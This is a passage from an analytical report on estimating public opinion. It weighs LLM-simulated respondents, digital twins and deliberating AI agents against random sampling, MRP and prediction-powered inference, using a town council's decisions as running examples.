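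Gudiño-Rosero used six models to predict the opinion of 267 volunteers, more of them liberal than conservative, and makes no claim about Brazilians in general. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without. Such unequal accuracy can reverse an outcome, as it did for the parking fee. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' answers in more than 30 per cent of cases.

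The models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are very old. Newer models might do better, but tests from 2026 give little reason to assume they can replace a survey.

### Surveys of simulated people

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of surveys answered by digital twins, which are simulated respondents based on profiles of real people. Pew found that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew's policy is that only real people answer its surveys (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and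 is not – using AI in our work*).

Counting only each person's most likely answer, an error described in the section on predicted votes, could both exaggerate differences between groups and produce near-unanimity. If 55 per cent of younger residents and 45 per cent of older ones support a proposal, this error turns the figures into 100 per cent and zero. If the figures were 70 and 55 per cent, everyone in town would appear to support it.

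A test by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, fits this explanation. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and then tried to reproduce the results with a language model. The error in the distribution of answers was three times as large when the model simulated individuals from their demographic traits as when it estimated the overall percentages directly, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific has a commercial interest in human respondents, but that matters less here because the comparison is between two ways of using a model. A council that wants a rough guess should probably ask the model for the town's percentages rather than simulate residents.

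*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income or employment. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other people.

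A model can be less accurate than the overall average even when it correctly predicts which group is more supportive. If real support is 55 per cent in one group and 45 in another, predicting the average of 50 for both is wrong by 5 points for each. A model that predicts 65 and 35 is wrong by 10 points for each. If a model gets the overall level right, it does worse than the average whenever it predicts a gap more than twice the real one, or a gap in the wrong direction.

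*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are, apparently the opposite of Pew's result. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found that models exaggerated differences on some topics and understated them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased real differences on some questions about access to services and other lived experience, even though these are closer to the circumstances where *Necessary for What?* found that differences survived. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A council therefore can't correct the results by stretching or shrinking every gap by a fixed amount.

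Adding more personal details may not help if the model treats every detail as relevant. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) varied one demographic trait in the prompt at a time and found that every trait tested affected the answers, even where the human data showed no such effect. The simulated answers also covered too narrow a range, and answers to different questions were too consistent with one another. A council that analysed them might find a strong link between, say, age and support for the bike lane when no such link exists among residents.

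### Digital twins with detailed profiles

Perhaps demographic traits alone give a model too little information. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "digital twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, thinking, economic choices and other subjects. They then ran 19 preregistered studies on the real people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. Several studies were new, so the model couldn't have seen their results in training.

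A twin's accuracy depended on how far its answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins were 75 per cent accurate on average, but random answers scored 63 per cent. Twins built from 14 demographic traits did about as well as those with full profiles.

The full profiles did improve the correlation between twins' and people's answers, to an average of about 0.2. Accuracy and correlation can change independently. If all answers lie between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, predicting 50 for everyone is at least 90 per cent accurate but does not distinguish higher scorers from lower ones. For one outcome, a person's sense of lacking control, full profiles raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89 to 91 per cent.

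For a collective judgement, the average matters most, and the full profiles didn't make the twins' average more accurate. It differed from the human average by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which would be about 18 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question. Peng and colleagues equate this to the error from asking about ten people. That slightly overstates the twins' accuracy, because squaring the average error gives too little weight to the largest misses. Comparing average errors directly gives a figure of about five people.

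The comparison is very different for correlation. A standard machine-learning model would need about 180 people's answers to the new question to match the twins, which needed none. The twins could therefore help the council guess which residents are more likely to object to a proposal, perhaps so that it can invite them to a meeting, though a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. They are much less useful for estimating how many residents object.

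The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins did worse on politics than on social behaviour or personality, and were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. This is a concern for anyone relying on twins to represent residents who rarely take part in consultations.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations based on interviews and survey answers did much better than ones based on demographics. Park and colleagues tested many questions from an established survey about people's lives and opinions, the subjects their participants had just described. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about unfamiliar situations, such as whether a person would share a particular article. The two teams also calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's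 answers across questions, so a simulation can score well by giving higher ratings to the things nearly everybody rates higher. That doesn't help with the correlation Peng and colleagues used, which compared different people's answers to the same question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Simulations tend to do best on questions that are common in real surveys. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

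Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With 500 independent respondents, chance contributes less than two points on average, so nearly all the error must have come from the model. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help either. Verasight has an interest in these results, but they agree with the other evidence on bias, and its favourable figures for Trump's approval make a simple sales motive less likely.

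Elections should suit simulations because campaigns generate so many polls and so much news. After the 2026 midterms, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with averages of real polls from the same day in 14 Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for the averages of real polls, or about 4.2 and 3.2 points in one candidate's share of the vote. The difference isn't large, and 14 races are too few to establish how often it would recur.

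Older studies also had uneven results. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* found that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. But the answers varied too little, the links between people's traits and opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) simulated a Chilean survey based on a probability sample and reported accuracy above 90 per cent on questions about trust, though accuracy varied widely between questions. Even 90 per cent may not be better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

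A council can also learn little about its own proposals from a well-known approval rating. It would be most tempted to simulate residents' answers to a question that no survey has covered, but the evidence for simulation is weakest for such questions.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the model had | What it predicted | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudiño-Rosero | About 13 people's choices among the same proposals | Relative popularity | Those choices alone | Much better |
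| Ratto | Demographic traits | Groups' answers | The survey's average answer | Worse |
| Peng and colleagues | Each person's answers to about 500 other questions | Average answers to new questions | Demographic traits alone | About the same |

The different baselines explain much of the conflict. In the Brazilian study, the model only had to improve on a baseline of 13 people. Ratto's baseline uses the average answer from a full survey. In the Brazilian study, that baseline would have scored an $R^2$ of 100 per cent, which no model could beat, because the full sample's win rates were the target.

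A council that hasn't run a survey also doesn't have Ratto's baseline. The result shows that simulated groups are a poor way to break down a known average, but leaves open whether a model's guess is better than nothing when the average is unknown. A council rarely faces that choice, though, since it can usually ask a few dozen people. Asking thirty random residents would give an average error of about 7 points on an evenly split question, well below the 18 points for Peng and colleagues' twins.

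The models also had different data. The Brazilian models learned from answers to the same proposals, which gave them some evidence of what these particular people liked. The models in the other two studies had to infer answers from traits or from answers to different questions. Kim and Lee found a similar drop when they hid every answer to a survey question instead of scattered ones. Starting from real answers can also help a model predict how groups will answer, as it did for recent Claude models in Imam's tests when they received each question's national figure.

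Finally, the Brazilian study measured only the relative popularity of proposals. A model can get that right and still misjudge how many people support each proposal, as Model C did in the section on testing. A council can check for such errors by simulating answers to questions it has already asked, as *Necessary for What?* recommends, though this check gives less assurance about a proposal unlike any it has asked about before. If the council also asks some residents the new question, it can use their answers to correct the simulated ones, as the next section explains.

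### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

A simulated respondent answers a question once. An agent can also join a discussion, argue for its person's views and respond to other agents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea with 746 people, each of whom took part in three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities:

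- Direct discussion: the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people.
- Pluralistic agents: an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- Single AI: one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

Most people preferred to take part directly. They rated the agents above the single AI but below direct discussion, 68 per cent of the way from the first to the second for satisfaction and 82 per cent for perceived fairness. This is a good result for people who would otherwise have no say. However, even the direct discussion included only one human, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with a discussion among residents.

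Satisfaction also doesn't show that an agent said what its person would have said. A person might like a budget because it is a sensible compromise, or because the interview made them feel heard. Earlier in the project, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people wrote policy statements. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

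They then ran 5,947 budget discussions, again with simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Two residents with identical views could therefore have different amounts of influence because one wrote better instructions or paid for a better model, which isn't a problem in an ordinary vote. A council could reduce the difference by giving everyone the same model and message length, but agents that spoke later would still have an advantage.

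An agent's accuracy needs to be tested separately from people's satisfaction with it. In the study behind *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped to write their own agents and said how well the agents represented them. The researcher then planned to ask the agents and the people the same survey questions and compare their answers. The paper raises the possibility that helping to design an agent makes people trust it too much. If so, people's satisfaction would be a poorer guide to accuracy the more involved they had been.

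In *Habermolt*, the platform that delegates deliberation to AI representatives, an agent can form an opinion using only its memory of earlier conversations, or interview its user about the topic first. Opinions written from memory were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 on a scale where 1 means the texts are as similar as possible, compared with 0.649 after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had detailed profiles. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. The model seems to have filled gaps in its information about users with its own usual answer, which would defeat the purpose of giving every resident an agent. However, only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and similar people may simply have similar views.

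Researchers can also build agents from people's public records. In a later chapter of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero builds agents for Swiss members of parliament from their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party then discuss proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Their joint statements often covered more of the views within the party than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. However, parties usually try to sound united in public, so it is easy to cover more views than their official communications do.

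A harder test is whether simulated discussion changes opinions the way real discussion does. In 2017, a South Korean deliberative poll surveyed a panel of citizens before, during and after they studied and discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from the first survey's records of age, sex, province, occupation and party, and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each agent think alone.

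The agents were given only five facts per person, and agents based on interviews might have started closer to the panel. But their views could still change for the wrong reasons. Shao had agents replay human discussions of a reasoning task. Those based on reasoning models began with the mistaken beliefs of the people they represented, and 11 per cent of them had the right answer. By the end, 85 per cent did, because the models' own ability had overridden those beliefs. A dispute over a vacant lot has no correct answer, so agents discussing it might instead move towards whatever the model tends to favour.

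## Which methods give reliable judgements about a whole population?

Simulated respondents can misjudge the town's support by as much as a survey of a handful of people would, so a council that wants to know what all 100,000 residents think still needs to ask some of them. How useful their answers are depends mostly on how the council recruits them.

### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, every resident has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The council might draw addresses at random from a complete list and write to the ones drawn. In an opt-in sample, people select themselves, for example by clicking on an advertisement or joining a website that pays for completed surveys.

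In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) tested three probability samples and three opt-in samples for the Pew Research Center, each with about 5,000 American adults. They weighted all six in the same way and compared the results with government figures on 28 subjects, such as health, work and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability samples and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Pew runs one of the three probability panels, so it has a stake in the result, but anyone can check the government figures. Most opinions have no official figure to compare against, so the test can't show whether the gap is as large for a question like the one about the bike lane.

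Random selection also controls only who receives an invitation. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which Mercer and Lau attribute to civically engaged people being more willing to join. A council's own surveys are likely to have the same bias, but the resulting error is often small. If voters and non-voters differ by 20 points on an issue, a nine-point excess of voters shifts the estimate by about two points.

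Opt-in samples also include some people who take part only for the reward. Mercer reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (August 2026) on an opt-in survey of 11,114 people that included four trap questions. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used a social network that doesn't exist. In all, 18 per cent fell for at least one trap.

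Many such respondents say yes to almost everything, which distorts estimates of rare views the most. If 8 per cent of a sample always says yes, a proposal with 40 per cent support appears to have 45 per cent, and one with 2 per cent support appears to have 10 per cent.

Removing people who failed the trap questions nearly eliminated this habit. Matching respondents to a register of voters made it worse, because many honest people declined to give their names and addresses. But all three screening methods that Mercer tried made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, close to Trump's narrow win. Screening put Harris ahead by 3 to 7 points. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which hid the fact that the genuine respondents included too many Harris voters. An opt-in poll can therefore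 get an election right because two errors cancel out, and they may not cancel out on the next question.

### How a large sample can mislead

A council might hope that a large enough consultation would make up for volunteers being unusual. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

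Here $f$ is the share of the population that took part, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes/no question. Meng's data defect correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer.

Suppose the town splits evenly on the bike lane, but 22 per cent of supporters vote online, compared with 18 per cent of opponents. The council receives 20,000 votes, and 11,000 of them, or 55 per cent, are in favour. Here $f$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is only 0.05, so the error is $0.05 \times 2 \times 0.5$, or five percentage points.

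A random sample of 100 people has a typical error of five points too. By Meng's measure, the effective sample size is at most

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

which is 100 here, so the 20,000 votes are worth about as much as 100 random ones. A council that treated them as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of 0.7 points and announce a clear majority that doesn't exist.

Population size matters a great deal when people select themselves, though it hardly matters for a random sample. Random selection keeps $\rho$ close to zero, and closer still in larger populations, but self-selection does not. Meng estimated from a large American survey that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for Trump voters in 2016. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

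Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people. The survey matches volunteers to a random draw of American adults on traits such as gender and race. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their estimates of Trump's vote were only as accurate as those from a random sample of 12 to 22 people. These estimates include nonvoters and don't use the survey's final weighting, so they overstate the error in its published results. But the typical error was still 12 points among confirmed voters, compared with 13 among all respondents.

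The formula is hard to use because nobody can calculate $\rho$ from a sample in which everyone took part. Researchers can calculate it after an election. When Chooi corrected the 2024 estimates using the correlation from 2016, the typical error fell from 13 points to 5, because the bias was similar in both years. A council could try the same correction if the town had held a full vote on a similar proposal.

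Meng's formula also assumes that every recorded answer is accurate, so it doesn't account for bogus respondents. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises it for leaving out errors other than sampling bias, and adds that it does little to show whether a survey can track changes over time. A consultation that always overstates support by five points would still measure a rise in support correctly, but the bias may not stay constant. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that events during the 2012 American presidential campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote.

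### Weighting and poststratification

The usual remedy is to give more weight to people from groups that took part less. Suppose 1,000 volunteers answer a question about the bike lane.

| Group | Share of town | Volunteers | Support among them | Estimate from a multilevel model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, centre | 30% | 600 | 75% | 75% |
| Older, centre | 20% | 250 | 60% | 60% |
| Younger, outskirts | 20% | 140 | 50% | 50% |
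| Older, outskirts | 30% | 10 | 10% | 25% |

Of all the volunteers, 67 per cent support the lane. Poststratification instead takes the support within each group and averages it using the groups' shares of the town:

$$0.3 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 10 = 47.5 \text{ per cent}$$

After weighting, there is no longer a majority, but this result depends heavily on the ten older residents of the outskirts. Each of them counts 60 times as much as a younger resident of the centre. If one more of them had said yes, the estimate for the town would have risen by three points. By Kish's formula for unequal weights, the 1,000 volunteers give only about as much precision as 104 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this figure accounts only for the uneven weights, not for any remaining selection bias.

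Multilevel regression and poststratification, usually shortened to MRP, makes small groups less erratic by borrowing information from similar ones:

1. The council divides the town into groups using traits that it knows for both the volunteers and the population.
2. It fits a model in which support depends on each trait. The model pulls an effect towards the average when few answers support it.
3. The model estimates support in every group, including those with few or no volunteers.
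4. The council averages these estimates using each group's share of the town.

In the centre, younger people support the lane by 3 to 1 and older people by 1.5 to 1, so being older halves the odds of support. If the same is true in the outskirts, where younger people split evenly, the odds for older people there are 1 to 2, or 33 per cent support. Among the ten volunteers from that group, support is 10 per cent. A model that lets each group differ somewhat from the general pattern will give an estimate between the two. With an estimate of 25 per cent, as in the table, support across the town is 52 per cent.

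That gives the bike lane majority support again. When the outcome depends on how a model handles ten people, the council would do better to survey more older residents in the outskirts than to refine the model.

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2013) is the best-known evidence for MRP. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled 345,858 users of the Xbox games console during the 45 days before the 2012 presidential election. Men made up 93 per cent of the sample but 47 per cent of the electorate, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, although he lost. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Each cell had about two respondents on average, so simple averages within cells would have been useless. Their model instead estimated each cell's answer by adding up the effects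 of the separate traits. On the day before the election, its estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points.

The average error across the states and Washington, DC was also small, at 2.5 points, which makes it less likely that the national result was luck. A council would find this hard to repeat. Party and past vote predict a presidential vote very well, and Wang and colleagues had exit polls of 101,638 people to show how common each combination of traits was. The council probably has no equally good predictor of opinions about a bike lane, and few towns have figures that combine residents' ages, neighbourhoods and political views.

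The method also assumes that the people who answer within each cell are like a random draw from that cell. Suppose 40 per cent of every cell favours the lane, and supporters are one and a half times as likely to volunteer as opponents. The volunteers in every cell then split evenly, so the estimate is 50 per cent however the council weights the cells. A better model of the same traits would give the same answer. If cycling explains who volunteers, the council could add it as a trait, but only if it recorded whether each volunteer cycles and knew how many residents in each cell do.

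### Correcting a model with real answers

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's predictions for many people with real answers from a few. The council first averages the predictions for a large number of residents. It then asks a random sample of residents the same question, measures the model's average error on them, and adds that to the first figure:

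$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ residents with only a prediction, $\tilde f_j$, and the second covers the $n$ residents who also gave a real answer, $Y_i$.

An earlier section described a model that predicted about 60 per cent support for a Sunday parking fee when the real figure was 45. Suppose the council asks 500 random residents and 46 per cent support the fee, while the model predicts 61 per cent for the same people. The model's predictions are 15 points too high on average, so the council lowers the estimate for all residents from 60 per cent to 45.

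The correction works for any model, because a consistent bias appears in both terms and cancels out. If a model predicted a yes from everybody, its average prediction would be 100 per cent and its average error would be −54 points. The estimate would then be 46 per cent, the same as the share of the 500 residents who said yes. The council would have gained nothing from the model, but its margin of error would still be correct.

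Any gain depends on how well the model distinguishes supporters from opponents. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when there are far more predictions than real answers, the best version of the method has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers and $r$ is the correlation between predictions and answers across residents. Without a model, the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. If the correlation is 0.5, then $1-r^2$ is 0.75, and 500 real answers are worth $500/0.75$, or about 667.

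| Correlation between predictions and answers | What 500 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

The digital twins in the last section correlated with the people they copied at about 0.2 on average, so they would add the equivalent of only 21 people. A model that gives every resident the same probability adds nothing, even if that probability exactly matches the town's real support. The number of predictions matters too. With a correlation of 0.5 but predictions for only 500 other residents, 500 real answers would be worth about 571.

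The original method can do worse than ignoring the model. The parking fee model predicts the answers of about 71 per cent of residents correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.46 with their answers. With the original method, 500 answers plus this model would give an estimate only as precise as about 468 answers without it, because the model's mistakes add more noise than its predictions remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a number chosen from the data, which is close to zero when the model is uninformative. For the parking fee, the best multiplier is about 0.46, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 632 answers without the model. The proof that this always helps applies to large samples. With twenty or thirty answers, the multiplier would be uncertain.

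The council could use the same correction for any result that is an average over residents, including Borda scores and win rates in one-to-one contests. But a correction for the whole town doesn't fix the figures for each neighbourhood. The council has to measure the model's error separately in each neighbourhood, and one with a fifth of the population would have only about 100 of the 500 answers.

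The guarantee requires the people who answer and the people with predictions to come from the same population. If the 500 are volunteers, any difference between their answers and the population's that the model doesn't predict will bias the estimate. The council also has to measure the model's error on answers it wasn't trained on. If the council has only these 500 people's answers, it can split them into parts and, for each part, measure the error of a model trained on the others.

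To calculate the model's average error on a new issue, such as the night bus, the council needs some residents' opinions on that issue. The model's error on the bike lane is a poor substitute because it may be in the opposite direction.

### Choosing which answers to collect

A developer training a chatbot needs labels for every person and every prompt, but can afford to collect only some of them from people. A language model can supply the rest, but it may predict some people's preferences much less accurately than others'.

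In October 2026, Ding and colleagues proposed a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) for choosing where to spend the real labels. It gives each person $i$ a utility $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A real label counts as having no error. The method then tries to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{p}}{p}$$

where $w_i$ is the person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. As with the power means in the section on learned voting rules, setting $p$ to 1 maximises the average, and lowering it favours whoever is worst off.

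Suppose Ana's utility is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6. The developer can ask one more question, which would raise Ana's utility by 0.03 if she is asked or Ben's by 0.02 if he is. If $p$ is 1, the developer should ask Ana. In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues also set $p$ to −5 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.5. With those values, asking Ben is worth nearly three times as much as asking Ana.

The developer doesn't know the real labels before collecting them, so WAPA uses three other language models to estimate how wrong the first one is. It repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best set of questions for a fixed budget, according to those estimates. But if all the models assign 99 per cent probability to the same wrong answer, WAPA will wrongly estimate almost no gain from asking that question and pick others instead. Earlier sections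 gave evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests this could happen often.

In the experiments, buying 20 per cent of the real labels with WAPA let the trained model close 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on real ones. The next best method closed 50 to 59 per cent. These ranges cover both new prompts for people in the training data and entirely new people.

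WAPA led the next best method by at most about half a point on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the whole gap was only a few points to begin with. The choice of whom to favour also had less effect than one might expect from the theory. On two of the datasets, varying the weights and $p$ changed each result for people in the training data by no more than 0.13 points.

A bigger reservation is that these training experiments didn't use real people. They used written profiles, with preference labels generated by a language model. Ding and colleagues tested WAPA's choice of questions on answers from real surveys, but they didn't train a model on the result. In a separate small test, 13 human raters judged responses to 96 combinations of a profile and a prompt. They ranked WAPA's responses about equal to those of the model trained on every label. However, the raters judged what would suit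 somebody else's profile, so the test didn't measure whether people were satisfied with responses to their own preferences.

The generalisation bound, mentioned in an earlier section, covers new people and new prompts. Apart from a constant factor, it limits the trained model's squared error to the sum of four terms. They are the average error remaining in the labels, the flexibility of the model, how closely the model fits its training labels, and a sampling term of

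$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

for $N$ people, $M$ prompts and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. The bound requires people and prompts drawn independently at random, and a choice of questions that doesn't depend on the answers. One of the datasets had 75 people and 616 prompts. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the sampling term alone is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of it because there were so few people. The bound supports collecting better labels from more people, but it is far too loose to confirm gains of a point or two. It also doesn't show that the fairest set of labels produces the fairest chatbot.

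WAPA deliberately asks some people more than others, so the answers it collects aren't a random sample. A developer that also wants to report what the population thinks should set aside part of its budget for randomly chosen people and questions.

### What each method needs

| Method | Main assumption | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | People who don't respond are like those who do, after weighting | A known margin of error | Willingness to respond depends on opinion |
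| MRP on volunteers | Within each group, volunteers are like everyone else | The right mix of groups | An unmeasured trait affects both opinions and who volunteers |
| Prediction-powered inference | The real answers are a random sample of the same population, on the same issue | A correct margin of error with any model | The real answers come from volunteers |
| WAPA | Other models can tell where the first one is wrong | The best use of a fixed budget, by those models' estimates | The models share a mistake |
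| Simulation alone | The model's errors cancel out on the new issue | Nothing | Most errors are in the same direction |

A council can combine several of these methods by writing to randomly chosen addresses, using MRP to adjust for who replied, and using a model's predictions to narrow the margin of error. If it already has 20,000 online votes, it can use them to train the model instead of counting them. The votes' bias then matters much less, because the random sample corrects it.

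### Public input at AI companies

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave, but readers can't judge the samples without knowing which public each company had in mind. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) describes a workshop speaker's polls, in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A sample of users would therefore be a poor substitute for a sample of citizens. Dai also questions the use of paid online participants, on whom most academic studies rely, because typical pay of up to $10 an hour is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. People willing to work for that may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age and income doesn't remove.

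In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis to vote on existing rules or add their own, which produced a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as "roughly representative" by age, gender, income and geography. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) calls it representative without qualification. The first description is more accurate, because a sample balanced on four traits can still differ from the public in other ways, such as interest in AI. A true random sample of 1,000 people would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points on each rule, but balancing a sample doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

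Votes on separate rules also don't show how people want conflicts between those rules resolved. Nearly everyone might approve both "be honest" and "be kind", but those votes don't show what a chatbot should say when the honest answer is unkind. The training process determines how the chatbot handles such conflicts, without a vote from the participants.

*Collective Constitutional AI* trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, then compared them. This is a reasonable way to test whether the public's rules change a model's behaviour. Testing whether the public would prefer the new behaviour would require showing both models' answers to a new random sample of Americans, on questions that played no part in writing the rules.

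OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI reports that people largely agreed with the document, and that it made changes where they didn't. With a sample this size, figures for single countries would be very uncertain. An even split over 20 countries would give about 50 people in each, and even a random sample of 50 has an average error of about six points on an evenly split question. A country or a minority could also mostly disagree with the document even if people largely agree overall.

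Participants ranked possible responses to a set of prompts. A follow-up from OpenAI explains that they also rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could write and rate their own criteria. Such ratings record strength of feeling, which a simple vote misses, but they give extra influence to anyone who uses the ends of the scale. If nine people rate a criterion −1 and one person rates it 10, the average is slightly positive. Each criterion written by a participant was seen and rated only by that person. These criteria may be a good source of ideas, but they can't show what a population wants until other people have rated them.

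The prompts were synthetic, based on realistic situations that touched on principles in the Model Spec, so problems that its writers hadn't thought of were less likely to come up. OpenAI could test whether the agreement extends to new issues by drawing prompts at random from real conversations and putting them to new participants.
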